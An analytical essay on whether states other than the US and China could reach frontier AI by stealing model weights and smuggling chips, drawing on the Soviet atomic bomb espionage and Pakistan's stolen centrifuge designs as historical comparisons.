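# Can smaller states reach frontier AI through theft and illicit procurement?

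## What frontier AI requires and which parts can be stolen or smuggled

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the ability to produce their successors. American companies build most of these models, and Chinese companies are closest behind. Could a smaller state, meaning any state other than the United States and China, reach the frontier by stealing models and buying embargoed chips? The question matters most to governments that rely on export controls, the laws that require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad.

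People disagree about whether smaller states can reach frontier AI through theft and illicit procurement, largely because a frontier developer consists of such different parts. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and the owner may not notice. Chips, power supply and experienced engineers cannot be copied. People therefore expect theft to close most of the gap if they think a state mainly needs the model, and rather little if they think it needs an organisation that can keep producing models.

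### Training and inference

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, images or other data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or work from it.

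Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and machine time. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount before the model can be used, while inference takes little at first and more with every added user and task. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more compute at the time of use. A stolen model therefore performs at its best only if its holder has ample compute to run it.

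### What a frontier developer has

Bengio and colleagues write that a developer needs extensive data, specialised labour and large-scale compute. A state can copy some parts of these inputs and buy others covertly, but it has to build up the rest.

- Weights are a file, so a thief can copy them whole, and whoever holds a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. How hard the copying is depends on the developer's defences, which the research organisation RAND grades on a five-level scale.

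- Training methods and code also copy, at least the written part. Some of the code suits only its owner's machines, though. Anthropic's software for spreading work across several makes of chip and several cloud providers took "years of significant investment to build", according to the company's stock market prospectus, which Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes. A thief with different hardware would have to redo a good deal of that.

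- Data copies too, though it is bulky. Much of it comes from the public internet anyway. The part worth stealing is what developers commission or generate themselves.

- Chips are physical goods, which a state can buy covertly but cannot duplicate. The term for this is illicit procurement: buying controlled goods through deception about who will receive or use them. It works, in limited numbers. One ring that American investigators broke up had sought around 7,000 chips, The Wire China reported, where leading companies need hundreds of thousands.

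- Data centres and their power supply have to go up on the ground, or a state can rent room in someone else's. They are hard to hide. For Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), analysts at that research institute located and sized the sites from satellite images, permits and in some cases drone footage.

- Experienced staff come only through training or hiring. A state can recruit an engineer, but it cannot make a second copy of one.

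Cheap electricity, which several smaller states have, reduces the cost of developing a frontier model only slightly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that energy makes up only 2 to 7 per cent of the cost, compared with 60 to 74 per cent for computing hardware and 22 to 33 per cent for research staff, excluding staff equity. A state still needs the power supply in place before it can use the chips.

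Staff are the hardest requirement to assess, because much of their value is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. A novice baker with a complete bread recipe will still spoil a few loaves before learning to tell by touch when the dough has been kneaded enough. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on this kind of knowledge.

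It is less clear how far the same holds for frontier AI. Developers do spend heavily on learning by trial. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a long and costly run. The article also describes Grok 4, a 2025 model that Elon Musk's AI company trained on more data than any earlier model. It was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some people suspect that it lacked improvements other labs had found. If they are right, a company with some of the largest data centres in the world, hiring from the same pool of engineers as its rivals, could not make up for missing know-how with hardware. Outsiders cannot tell whether that know-how was tacit, and so hard to steal, or a set of secrets that would fit in a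 document a thief could copy.

### Three meanings of "reach"

A state could "reach" frontier AI in any of these senses:

1. It holds a copy of a frontier model.
2. It runs that model at useful scale.
3. It produces the next one.

Arguments about theft often shift from one of these to another. Stealing a model's weights immediately gives the thief a complete copy, but the copy does nothing until someone runs it.

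Running the model takes chips, a building with power and a competent technical team. The number of chips depends on the use. OpenAI served around a billion people in 2025 with roughly half of its compute, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An intelligence service or a weapons laboratory would serve far fewer people, so a better measure is how many agents it could run, meaning frontier models working on tasks with many steps. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once. In proportion, a state with a thousandth of that memory could run 33,000 to 171,000. That would be a large workforce for most ministries, but a thousandth of the world's supply is also a large holding for a state under embargo.

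Producing the next model is the hardest task, and only a state that can do it has frontier AI in the full sense. It requires every ingredient at once, and far more compute than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the runs that produced released models. Most of the rest went to finding out what works, through experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

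This figure supports two opposite arguments. One is that a thief who takes only the weights gets the product of the last 10 per cent of the spending and none of the capacity to repeat it. The other is that a follower who learns what worked can skip most of the exploration and produce a comparable model for a fraction of the original cost. Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings at two Chinese companies behind the frontier, MiniMax and Z.ai. If followers skip experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, against 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's barely does. With three companies and wide error margins, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

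Running a stolen model may also help a state build the next one. Researchers at the leading labs now hand much of their work to AI agents. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A stolen model could presumably do the work of some of the engineers that a smaller state lacks, but the state would still need chips to run experiments.

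### The size of the frontier in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run on public record, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Newer runs have very probably used more than Grok 4's, but developers disclose little about their latest models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

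Some arithmetic gives a sense of what 5 × 10²⁶ operations demand. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. In the main part of training, developers get perhaps 15 to 35 per cent of that out of it, on the assumptions that Denain and Wu use. At the top of that range, 7,000 chips would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁴ × 7,000) ≈ 2 × 10⁸ seconds,

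or about six and a half years. A cluster of 100,000 would need five and a half months. Both figures cover one final run, with no experiments beforehand and no failures.

The leading developers have many more chips than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, as the number of H100s that would match the rated performance of a given stock of chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. SpaceX's AI division, the smallest of the five American labs Epoch AI covers, was using about 615,000. OpenAI's fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts of power, up from 0.2 two years earlier.

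Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, Forlini reports from the prospectus, and its commitments for the years ahead, including infrastructure, add up to $542 billion to $567 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so they don't have to pay the full cost up front. A state that cloud providers refuse to serve would have to, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs about $38 billion in initial capital.

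In November 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with an estimated 1,037 megawatts of IT power (the power available to the computing hardware). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second with about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about four in five of these data centre estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

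The figures a state would have to match are also rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the capacity chipmakers add worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves about 29 per cent for everyone else, including China.

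### Time saved

The natural measure of what theft contributes to a programme is how much later the programme would probably have succeeded without the stolen material. Nobody can observe that delay, so historians have to estimate it from what the programme's own scientists already knew, what else was holding them up, and how long comparable programmes took.

Leaving out this counterfactual can produce large errors. Suppose a state steals a reactor design that its own engineers would have needed four years to produce, but takes six years to gather enough uranium to start the reactor. The theft saves no time, because the state's own design would have been ready before the fuel. An estimate that ignored the counterfactual would put the saving at four years. A state that steals weights and then waits years for chips is in the same position.

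States can often download AI models for free instead of stealing them. Some developers publish their models' weights, and in October 2026 the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI. On that measure, a state that stole the best released model would be about half a year ahead of one that stole nothing. The lead would be longer if the state stole a model before its release, and it may well differ in other fields.

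Past weapons programmes are useful evidence because they are the best-documented cases of states seeking closely guarded technology through theft and covert purchase, and enough time has passed for archives to open and participants to talk. They are imperfect evidence for several reasons, most importantly that stolen AI models lose their value much faster than stolen weapons designs. A bomb design from 1945 would still destroy a city. GPT-4 was the leading model of early 2023, but by December 2025 the largest data centre could have repeated its training more than twenty times a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. A bomb programme also achieves its goal with a successful test, whereas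 a state that matches this year's best model has to do it again next year.

Other differences favour the thief. A bomb design still requires years of industrial work, while stolen weights will run as soon as the hardware is ready. Chips are also much easier to get than enriched uranium ever was. By the time of Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, nearly all to ordinary commercial buyers. A smaller state could therefore probably get a working model through theft sooner than the weapons cases suggest, though the model would probably also lose its value sooner.

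## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1941 to 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Its designers had copied an American bomb from plans that spies passed to Moscow. Few thefts of technology are better documented, because Soviet archives began to open while several of the bomb's designers were still alive to talk about it. The records show roughly how much time a stolen design saves a country that still has to build everything else.

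### What the spies delivered

The first important document was a report to the British government by the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists who had concluded that a uranium bomb was possible. A Soviet agent passed it on in October 1941. Moscow did nothing with it for about a year, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The German army was closing in on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and the intelligence service, suspected a trap. An intelligence officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) recalled that Beria feared the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work that led nowhere.

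Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead it, then read the British report and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

The most valuable material came from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, especially its design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Two physicists there supplied the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945 and dropped on Nagasaki in August. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933 and came to Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team. Theodore Hall was an American who offered his services to the Soviet Union that year, at 19. Having two separate accounts that agreed reassured Soviet leaders who feared planted information, and Soviet scientists who expected severe punishment if their own test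 failed.

The physicist Yakov Terletsky, who after the war joined the office that handled this material, found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes. Many concerned reactors and uranium separation, so the material went well beyond the bomb's design. The list of spies may still be incomplete. Historians identified one more, Oscar Seborer, about 70 years after his spying, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

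The Soviet Union also learned a good deal from the Smyth Report, an official history of the project that the American government published within a week of Hiroshima. It revealed the scale of the effort and pointed to methods that had worked. Soviet managers used it as a checklist and as a primer for the thousands of engineers they were bringing in. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, approved its release because he thought the valuable secrets lay in the technical details it omitted. His critics thought the general outline would save a rival the most time. The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, mostly sides with the critics, though he adds that neither side knew how many of the details spies were supplying. For example, the report contained little on the plutonium bomb, as Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, and Fuchs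 and Hall filled that gap.

### What the Soviet Union still had to build

Before Hiroshima, the Soviet project employed perhaps a thousand people, and in May 1945 its leaders asked for only about 400 more. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's top priority. According to official figures cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people were working on it by 1951. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 prospected or mined inside the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. That left about 100,000 for the weapons laboratory, the reactors and the separation plants. Stolen documents could shorten the work of some people in this last group, but they did little to reduce the labor needed for mining.

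Uranium was the worst shortage. Groves had quietly secured 97 per cent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo, Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its own. Soviet physicists searching occupied Germany that year had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov reckoned that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, about as much time as some people think Fuchs saved the whole programme. American troops had removed ten times as much from an area that was about to pass to Soviet control. The shortage eased only after 1946, when prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany.

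The plants also had problems. Operators had to close the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants, which concentrate the form of uranium that a bomb needs, produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had originally given 1947 as the date for the first bombs, so the 1949 test that surprised Washington was two years behind the Soviet schedule.

Skilled people were also scarce. About 200 specialists came from Germany to work on enrichment and related problems. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design laboratory, asked for 70 staff, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. His physicists had little experience of manufacturing, and in 1948 the laboratory had to bring in a veteran mechanical engineer to run that work, according to a chapter by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

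Groves had foreseen most of these obstacles, and in late 1945 his forecasts of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from five to twenty years. Gordin thinks Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviet Union down but underestimated Stalin's ability to overcome it by sacrificing the civilian economy and stripping factories from Eastern Europe.

### How much time the theft saved

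Estimates of the saving vary, and so do the grounds for them:

- *One to two years.* Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave this figure for Fuchs alone in a magazine interview, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). The newspaper reports no reasoning behind it. Dean was in a good position to know what Fuchs had known. He was in a poor position to know how far Soviet scientists would have got alone, because the United States had no agents on the ground there.

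- *About a year and a half to three years.* Holloway wrote that the best estimates suggest a Soviet bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, Carnegie Quarterly reports. He bases this on the state of Soviet science. By 1941 Khariton and a colleague, Yakov Zeldovich, had already worked out much of the theory of an explosive chain reaction. This is an expert's judgement and not a calculation, but Holloway had interviewed the designers and read more of the record than almost anyone else in the West.

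- *Six months to two years.* History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, a review of a biography by the physicist Frank Close, gives this range as a recent estimate of Fuchs's contribution. It does not name the person who made it.

All of these estimates are consistent with espionage having saved the Soviet Union a year and a half to two years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because later writers probably knew the earlier figures and two of the estimates leave out Hall and the remaining sources.

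Forecasts from the time offer a rough check. American forecasters did not allow for espionage, so they were in effect predicting when the Soviet Union would get a bomb without it. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted a bomb in about five years, or 1951. CIA analysts that year predicted 1950 to 1953, and by December 1947 they doubted that a bomb could come before 1953, according to *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. Bethe and Seitz's forecast is very close to Holloway's estimate. But forecasters also failed to allow for the scale of Stalin's effort, and most of them did not know how short of uranium he was. The first error would make a forecast too late and the second would make it too early, so the match may be luck. Gordin also points out that people kept predicting "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

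The participants also disagreed about how much espionage had helped. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the bomb as their own achievement, which infuriated the scientists. *The Khariton version*, by Khariton and Smirnov, rejected the claim. Khariton said elsewhere that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work, because his own teams had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. But Khariton had a reputation to defend, and Kurchatov had written privately to a senior official that espionage allowed him to "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Kurchatov's letter is probably better evidence, although he depended on the intelligence service for more material and may have overstated its help.

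In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin doubts that espionage saved any time. Soviet scientists put so much work into checking, rechecking and adapting the stolen data that they may have lost whatever time it saved. Secrecy caused much of this duplication. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and they did the work again themselves. According to one story, he would take a new formula from his theorists, compare it with the papers in his safe, and send them away to try again. Gordin accepts that the spies spared the Soviet Union a great deal of uncertainty.

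He is right that a stolen answer is less useful when nobody trusts it. But checking a design is normally quicker than inventing one, and even the scientists who resented the intelligence officers admitted that the stolen material had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches. The theft therefore probably saved some time, though perhaps closer to one year than three.

Stolen plans can also make a programme's finish date less uncertain. Suppose that a programme without them would finish between 1949 and 1953, depending on luck. Good plans might remove the risk of the later dates even if they did not bring the earliest one forward. A government that knows a weapon is coming can plan around it. Some historians think Stalin supported the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he expected his own bomb to deter the Americans. If they are right, a delay of even a year or two might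 have changed the course of the Korean War.

### The plutonium design and the shortage of ore

The theft did the most damage by undermining the Western control on uranium. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium. Its design was the simpler of the two wartime types, but enrichment needs vast plants, and poor ore makes it slower and more expensive. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium, and low-grade ore was good enough for that. The difficult part was the bomb's design, which used conventional explosives to squeeze the plutonium inwards.

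A state with little good ore would therefore prefer plutonium if it could solve the design problem. Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet Union a proven solution. Fuchs also warned that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simpler kind of bomb. Los Alamos had discovered this in 1944 and had to abandon a design. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure and could easily have made the same mistake.

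Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the first Soviet bomb would have used uranium if the enriched material had been ready sooner. It was ready in 1951, so even without a plutonium design, the Soviet Union could perhaps have tested a bomb from that year on. This fits his estimate of 1951 or 1952 fairly well.

Controls on materials therefore depend partly on keeping designs secret. The leak of the plutonium design weakened control of uranium when that control was strongest. The control would not have lasted anyway, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it. A leaked AI training method that produced the same model with fewer or older chips would weaken chip controls in a similar way. Stolen weights are an even clearer equivalent, since a state under embargo would not need to train the model at all.

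### Tacit knowledge and the British bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi offer a more general reason to doubt that stolen plans save much time. They distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which is information "that can be formulated in words or symbols" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). If explicit knowledge were enough, a state with the nuclear material, a detailed diagram and good instructions could build a bomb without much trouble. If tacit knowledge matters, the state would have to relearn through practice what the original builders had learned, and its copy might differ slightly from the original.

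Their evidence starts with Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to go there because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the plutonium arrived. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, mostly because practical problems the physicists had thought trivial turned out to be difficult.

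MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed later American designers, who insisted that even the best computer models could not replace the judgement gained from testing and from working beside experienced colleagues. Dennis adds that the American laboratories needed roughly ten years to train an excellent astrophysicist as a weapons designer, and had only about 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War. Such knowledge can be lost when people retire. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) counts this loss among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

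The Soviet programme fits the argument reasonably well. It had a detailed description of the American bomb, but its only contact with the people who built it was through spies' reports. It took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project.

Britain is a better test because it had people as well as information. More than twenty scientists had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission, and several had played central roles. An American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British had left their written records behind. When Britain began work on its own bomb in 1947, the veterans wrote a manual from memory, hoping to copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs, who had helped the Soviet programme by passing it written information, worked on the British one in person. He was especially useful because spying had given him an outstanding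 memory of the laboratory's work.

Even so, Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. The veterans could list the parts but often did not know how to make them. An early plan for the whole atomic research establishment had assumed fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 scientific, technical and office staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon alone. The team also gave up on an exact copy, partly for safety reasons, and changed the design twice.

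Britain's experience is good evidence that a design is not enough, but weaker evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge held Britain back. If experienced people were decisive, Britain should have finished faster than the Soviet Union, which had none from Los Alamos. Instead, Britain took five years and the Soviet Union took four. One explanation is that the know-how belonged to an organisation of thousands, so twenty people could bring home only a small part of it. Another is that Britain spent less on producing nuclear material and gave the project lower priority. Other parts of the government would not release skilled staff, a problem Stalin's officials did not have.

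### Objections to the tacit-knowledge argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi raise many of the objections themselves. The most serious is that every country after the United States had to produce its own nuclear material while it designed the weapon. A slow programme may therefore have been waiting for plutonium, and nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The same problem affects estimates of the time that theft saved. If Khariton's team would have had its own working design by the time the plutonium was ready in 1949, the stolen design saved no time, except by steering the programme towards plutonium.

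The missing knowledge may also have been explicit. Physicists who struggled to cast metal or explosives may have lacked only facts that metallurgists and engineers had already written down, which a thief could copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the historical evidence is against this, but they call their conclusion tentative because historians had not written with the question in mind.

When MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing, in the mid-1990s, every country's first test outside the United States seemed to have worked, which would be surprising if the craft were very hard to relearn. North Korea has since become an exception, with a first test in 2006 that was much weaker than planned. The clearest earlier failures were American. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the documents from Los Alamos, but its first two tests, in 1953, failed. Livermore had deliberately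 tried something new, though, so its failures are weak evidence about how hard it is to copy a bomb.

Livermore later asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified material, an experiment described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. This counts against the idea that design needs an apprenticeship. We can't learn much from it about manufacture, where Los Alamos, Khariton and the British had most of their trouble.

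States can also buy products that replace some of the tacit knowledge they would otherwise need. Much of the work that took a team of specialists in 1945 can now be done with a computer program or a machine that anyone with money can order. But Iraq still had no bomb by the Gulf War of 1991, even though from the mid-1970s it had collected the published science, bought much of its equipment from Western companies and had plenty of computing power. According to the assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi follow, its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981.

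Dennis's conclusion seems the fairest, that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a determined programme but makes it slower and more expensive, with more failures early on. For AI, this lack matters mainly to a state that wants to produce the next model itself, since the skills needed to run a stolen one are much more ordinary.

### A great power with first-rate physicists

The Soviet Union was far better placed to use stolen material than most states would be. It had built a strong community of physicists in the 1920s and 1930s. Khariton had earned his doctorate at Cambridge, and Nikolay Semyonov, whose institute hosted some of the early work, later won a Nobel Prize. These scientists could tell good intelligence reports from bad ones and work out what was missing. According to Holloway, they later developed the hydrogen bomb independently. The government could also put 600,000 people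 to work on the project, many of them prisoners, even though the country had just lost some 26 million people in the war.

The Soviet Union's spies were also unusual. Fuchs and Hall volunteered out of conviction, at a time when communism appealed to many educated people in the West. A smaller state today might find sympathisers among its emigrants, or pay for help, but it could hardly count on such capable volunteers in the leading laboratory.

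Theft could save other countries more than the one or two years it saved the Soviet Union. A state with weaker scientists would take much longer to produce a design alone, so it could gain more time from a stolen one, as long as it had enough skill to use it. Pakistan, which began with centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s, was much closer to this case than the Soviet Union was.

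## Pakistan's stolen centrifuge designs, 1975 to 1998

Pakistan is the strongest case of a poorer state succeeding with stolen designs. In August 1974 American intelligence analysts expected no Pakistani bomb before 1980, and then only with extensive foreign help. Pakistan got that help through theft when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in Amsterdam, copied plans for a European uranium enrichment plant and took them home. By 1983 Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

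The plans were for gas centrifuges. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, but a uranium bomb needs the slightly lighter uranium-235. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant passes it through a long series of them.

### How the designs reached Pakistan

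Pakistan wanted a nuclear bomb before it had any stolen designs. In January 1972, a month after losing what is now Bangladesh in a war, its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, asked the country's nuclear scientists for a bomb within three years. They first planned to use plutonium. Foreign companies would build civilian plants in Pakistan, and Pakistani engineers would use what they learned there to build their own (Perkovich 2006, *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?*). After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, supplier countries became much more cautious, and Pakistan's leaders did not want to wait.

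The main events after that decision were:

- *May 1972.* Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm. Its parent company was a contractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, according to the extract from David Albright's *Peddling Peril* on the website of its publisher, Simon & Schuster.
- *1974.* After India's test, Khan wrote to Bhutto to offer his services, and they met in Pakistan that December.
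- *December 1975.* Khan left the Netherlands. In January 1976 he began work on enrichment in Pakistan, and soon had his own laboratory and a plant under construction at Kahuta, near Rawalpindi.
- *4 June 1978.* Khan's team "got the right product" from a centrifuge for the first time, he told a friend in a letter that Common Dreams (2007) reprinted.
- *1982 or 1983.* Khan later claimed that Kahuta was making weapon-grade uranium by 1982, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports. The National Security Archive's date for having enough for one weapon is 1983. Over the next two years Pakistan tested a device without nuclear fuel, to see whether the components worked.
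- *1987.* Pakistan had a rudimentary nuclear weapon capability by this year, in Perkovich's judgement.
- *28 May 1998.* Pakistan announced five nuclear explosions, two weeks after a series of Indian tests.

Pakistan took about seven years after Khan's return to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. That is a better measure of the programme's speed than the date of the 1998 tests, because Pakistan could have tested a bomb at least a decade earlier and chose not to.

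### What Khan brought and what he found

Khan returned with blueprints for a Urenco plant and, by one Pakistani account that Perkovich cites, parts of at least one centrifuge. His engineers could therefore start from a machine they knew would work. But the blueprints were incomplete. Dutch engineers had found a way to stop the centrifuges from vibrating until they crashed, but Khan did not have it, so his team had to solve that problem for itself.

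Khan also had a list of about 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, thinks the list was perhaps more important than the designs. This is plausible, because Pakistan could not make many of the parts itself and the designs were not much use without them. Its buyers eventually dealt with hundreds of companies in twenty or more countries, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. Many of the sellers were keen. "They literally begged us to buy their equipment," Khan said in 2001, in a publication quoted by the Arms Control Association. A state looking for advanced AI chips has far fewer sellers to choose from, since a handful of companies design nearly all of these chips.

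The value of Khan's own experience is harder to judge. He had spent three and a half years around people who built centrifuges, while nobody in the Soviet bomb project had spent comparable time at Los Alamos. He credited his "long stay in Europe" and his knowledge of its manufacturers for his laboratory having working prototypes within two years. But he had good reason to exaggerate. He was in a bitter feud with Munir Ahmad Khan, who ran Pakistan's atomic energy commission and the plutonium work, and the laboratory at Kahuta was later named after A. Q. Khan. In a review of Feroz Khan's history of the programme, *Eating Grass*, the Arms Control Association calls A. Q. Khan the least reliable of the scientists who have told the story.

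*Eating Grass* draws on interviews with many people besides Khan who worked on enrichment, plutonium, warheads, missiles and foreign purchasing. Khan's stolen plans covered only the production of bomb fuel, so other people had to design the weapon. Pakistan was short of highly trained engineers, but it had a nuclear research establishment and a Canadian-supplied power reactor near Karachi. Its workshops also learned to copy some of the equipment it had first bought abroad.

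China probably helped as well. Khan went to Beijing for Mao's funeral in September 1976 and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the stolen technology, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). Pakistan later helped China to build an enrichment plant, and China supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. If this is right, Pakistan also benefited from the stolen designs by trading them for material that would have taken time to make. Some of the programme's speed would then have come from an ally, and a state without a friendly neighbouring nuclear power should expect to go more slowly.

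The designs and the contacts were probably the two largest contributions, but we have no good way to separate them from Khan himself. He brought the designs, knew how to read them and knew whom to call. A thief who copies a file over a network gets only the designs.

### What Western officials knew

The Dutch had the earliest warning and perhaps the best chance to stop the theft. In 1975 officials at Urenco's plant in Almelo asked FDO to take Khan back to Amsterdam, where the firm put him in a department that had nothing to do with the plant. The Dutch security service began an inquiry. Neighbours told investigators that a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates often stopped at Khan's house, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. Khan left the country before the inquiry got much further.

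British officials found the next clue when Pakistan bought inverters, electrical equipment that centrifuges need, from the British operation of the American company Emerson Electric. A New York Times report of April 1979 dated the discovery to 1977, according to a British government file described in NonPro Archive's *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023), while the National Security Archive dates it to 1978. In the summer of 1978 a Labour member of parliament publicly asked the government whether it knew that Pakistan was buying equipment suitable for centrifuges. Britain did not restrict the exports until that autumn.

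Washington was slower, even though it had been working with the British, Dutch and West Germans since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret (Burr 2019, *Maintain Impediments*). That secrecy may have made analysts complacent. In 1974 they thought it "highly unlikely" that any country could build a centrifuge plant without the United States noticing, and they did not consider that they might notice too late. They expected Pakistan to use plutonium, and for two years American diplomats worked mainly to stop France from selling Pakistan a plant to extract it. They succeeded in August 1978, but by then Khan's first centrifuges were running. Perkovich writes that the French plant had become an unintended decoy.

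A CIA study of 26 April 1978 concluded that even a very crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away". Khan's successful run came less than six weeks later. In September, American officials knew that Pakistan was shopping for centrifuge parts but still thought it could not solve the technical problems, according to Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*.

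The assessment changed completely in January 1979, when American intelligence reported that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical designs, plans and expertise, and might already have the main missing components. Analysts now expected Pakistan to have enough enriched uranium for a test by 1983, or more likely 1984. They knew how long a centrifuge plant took to build, and the accuracy of this forecast suggests that their earlier ones failed because they did not know about the theft.

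### Why detection did not stop the programme

Pakistan could buy much of what it needed without breaking the seller's export laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls, listed items that its members would sell only under international safeguards. The list covered specifically nuclear equipment but not dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, such as inverters. British officials called this a "potentially serious loophole" in November 1978 and asked other governments to close it, but the group did not agree to a dual-use list for quite a few years, according to the National Security Archive (2011). By then Pakistan had received one shipment of inverters and was learning to make its own.

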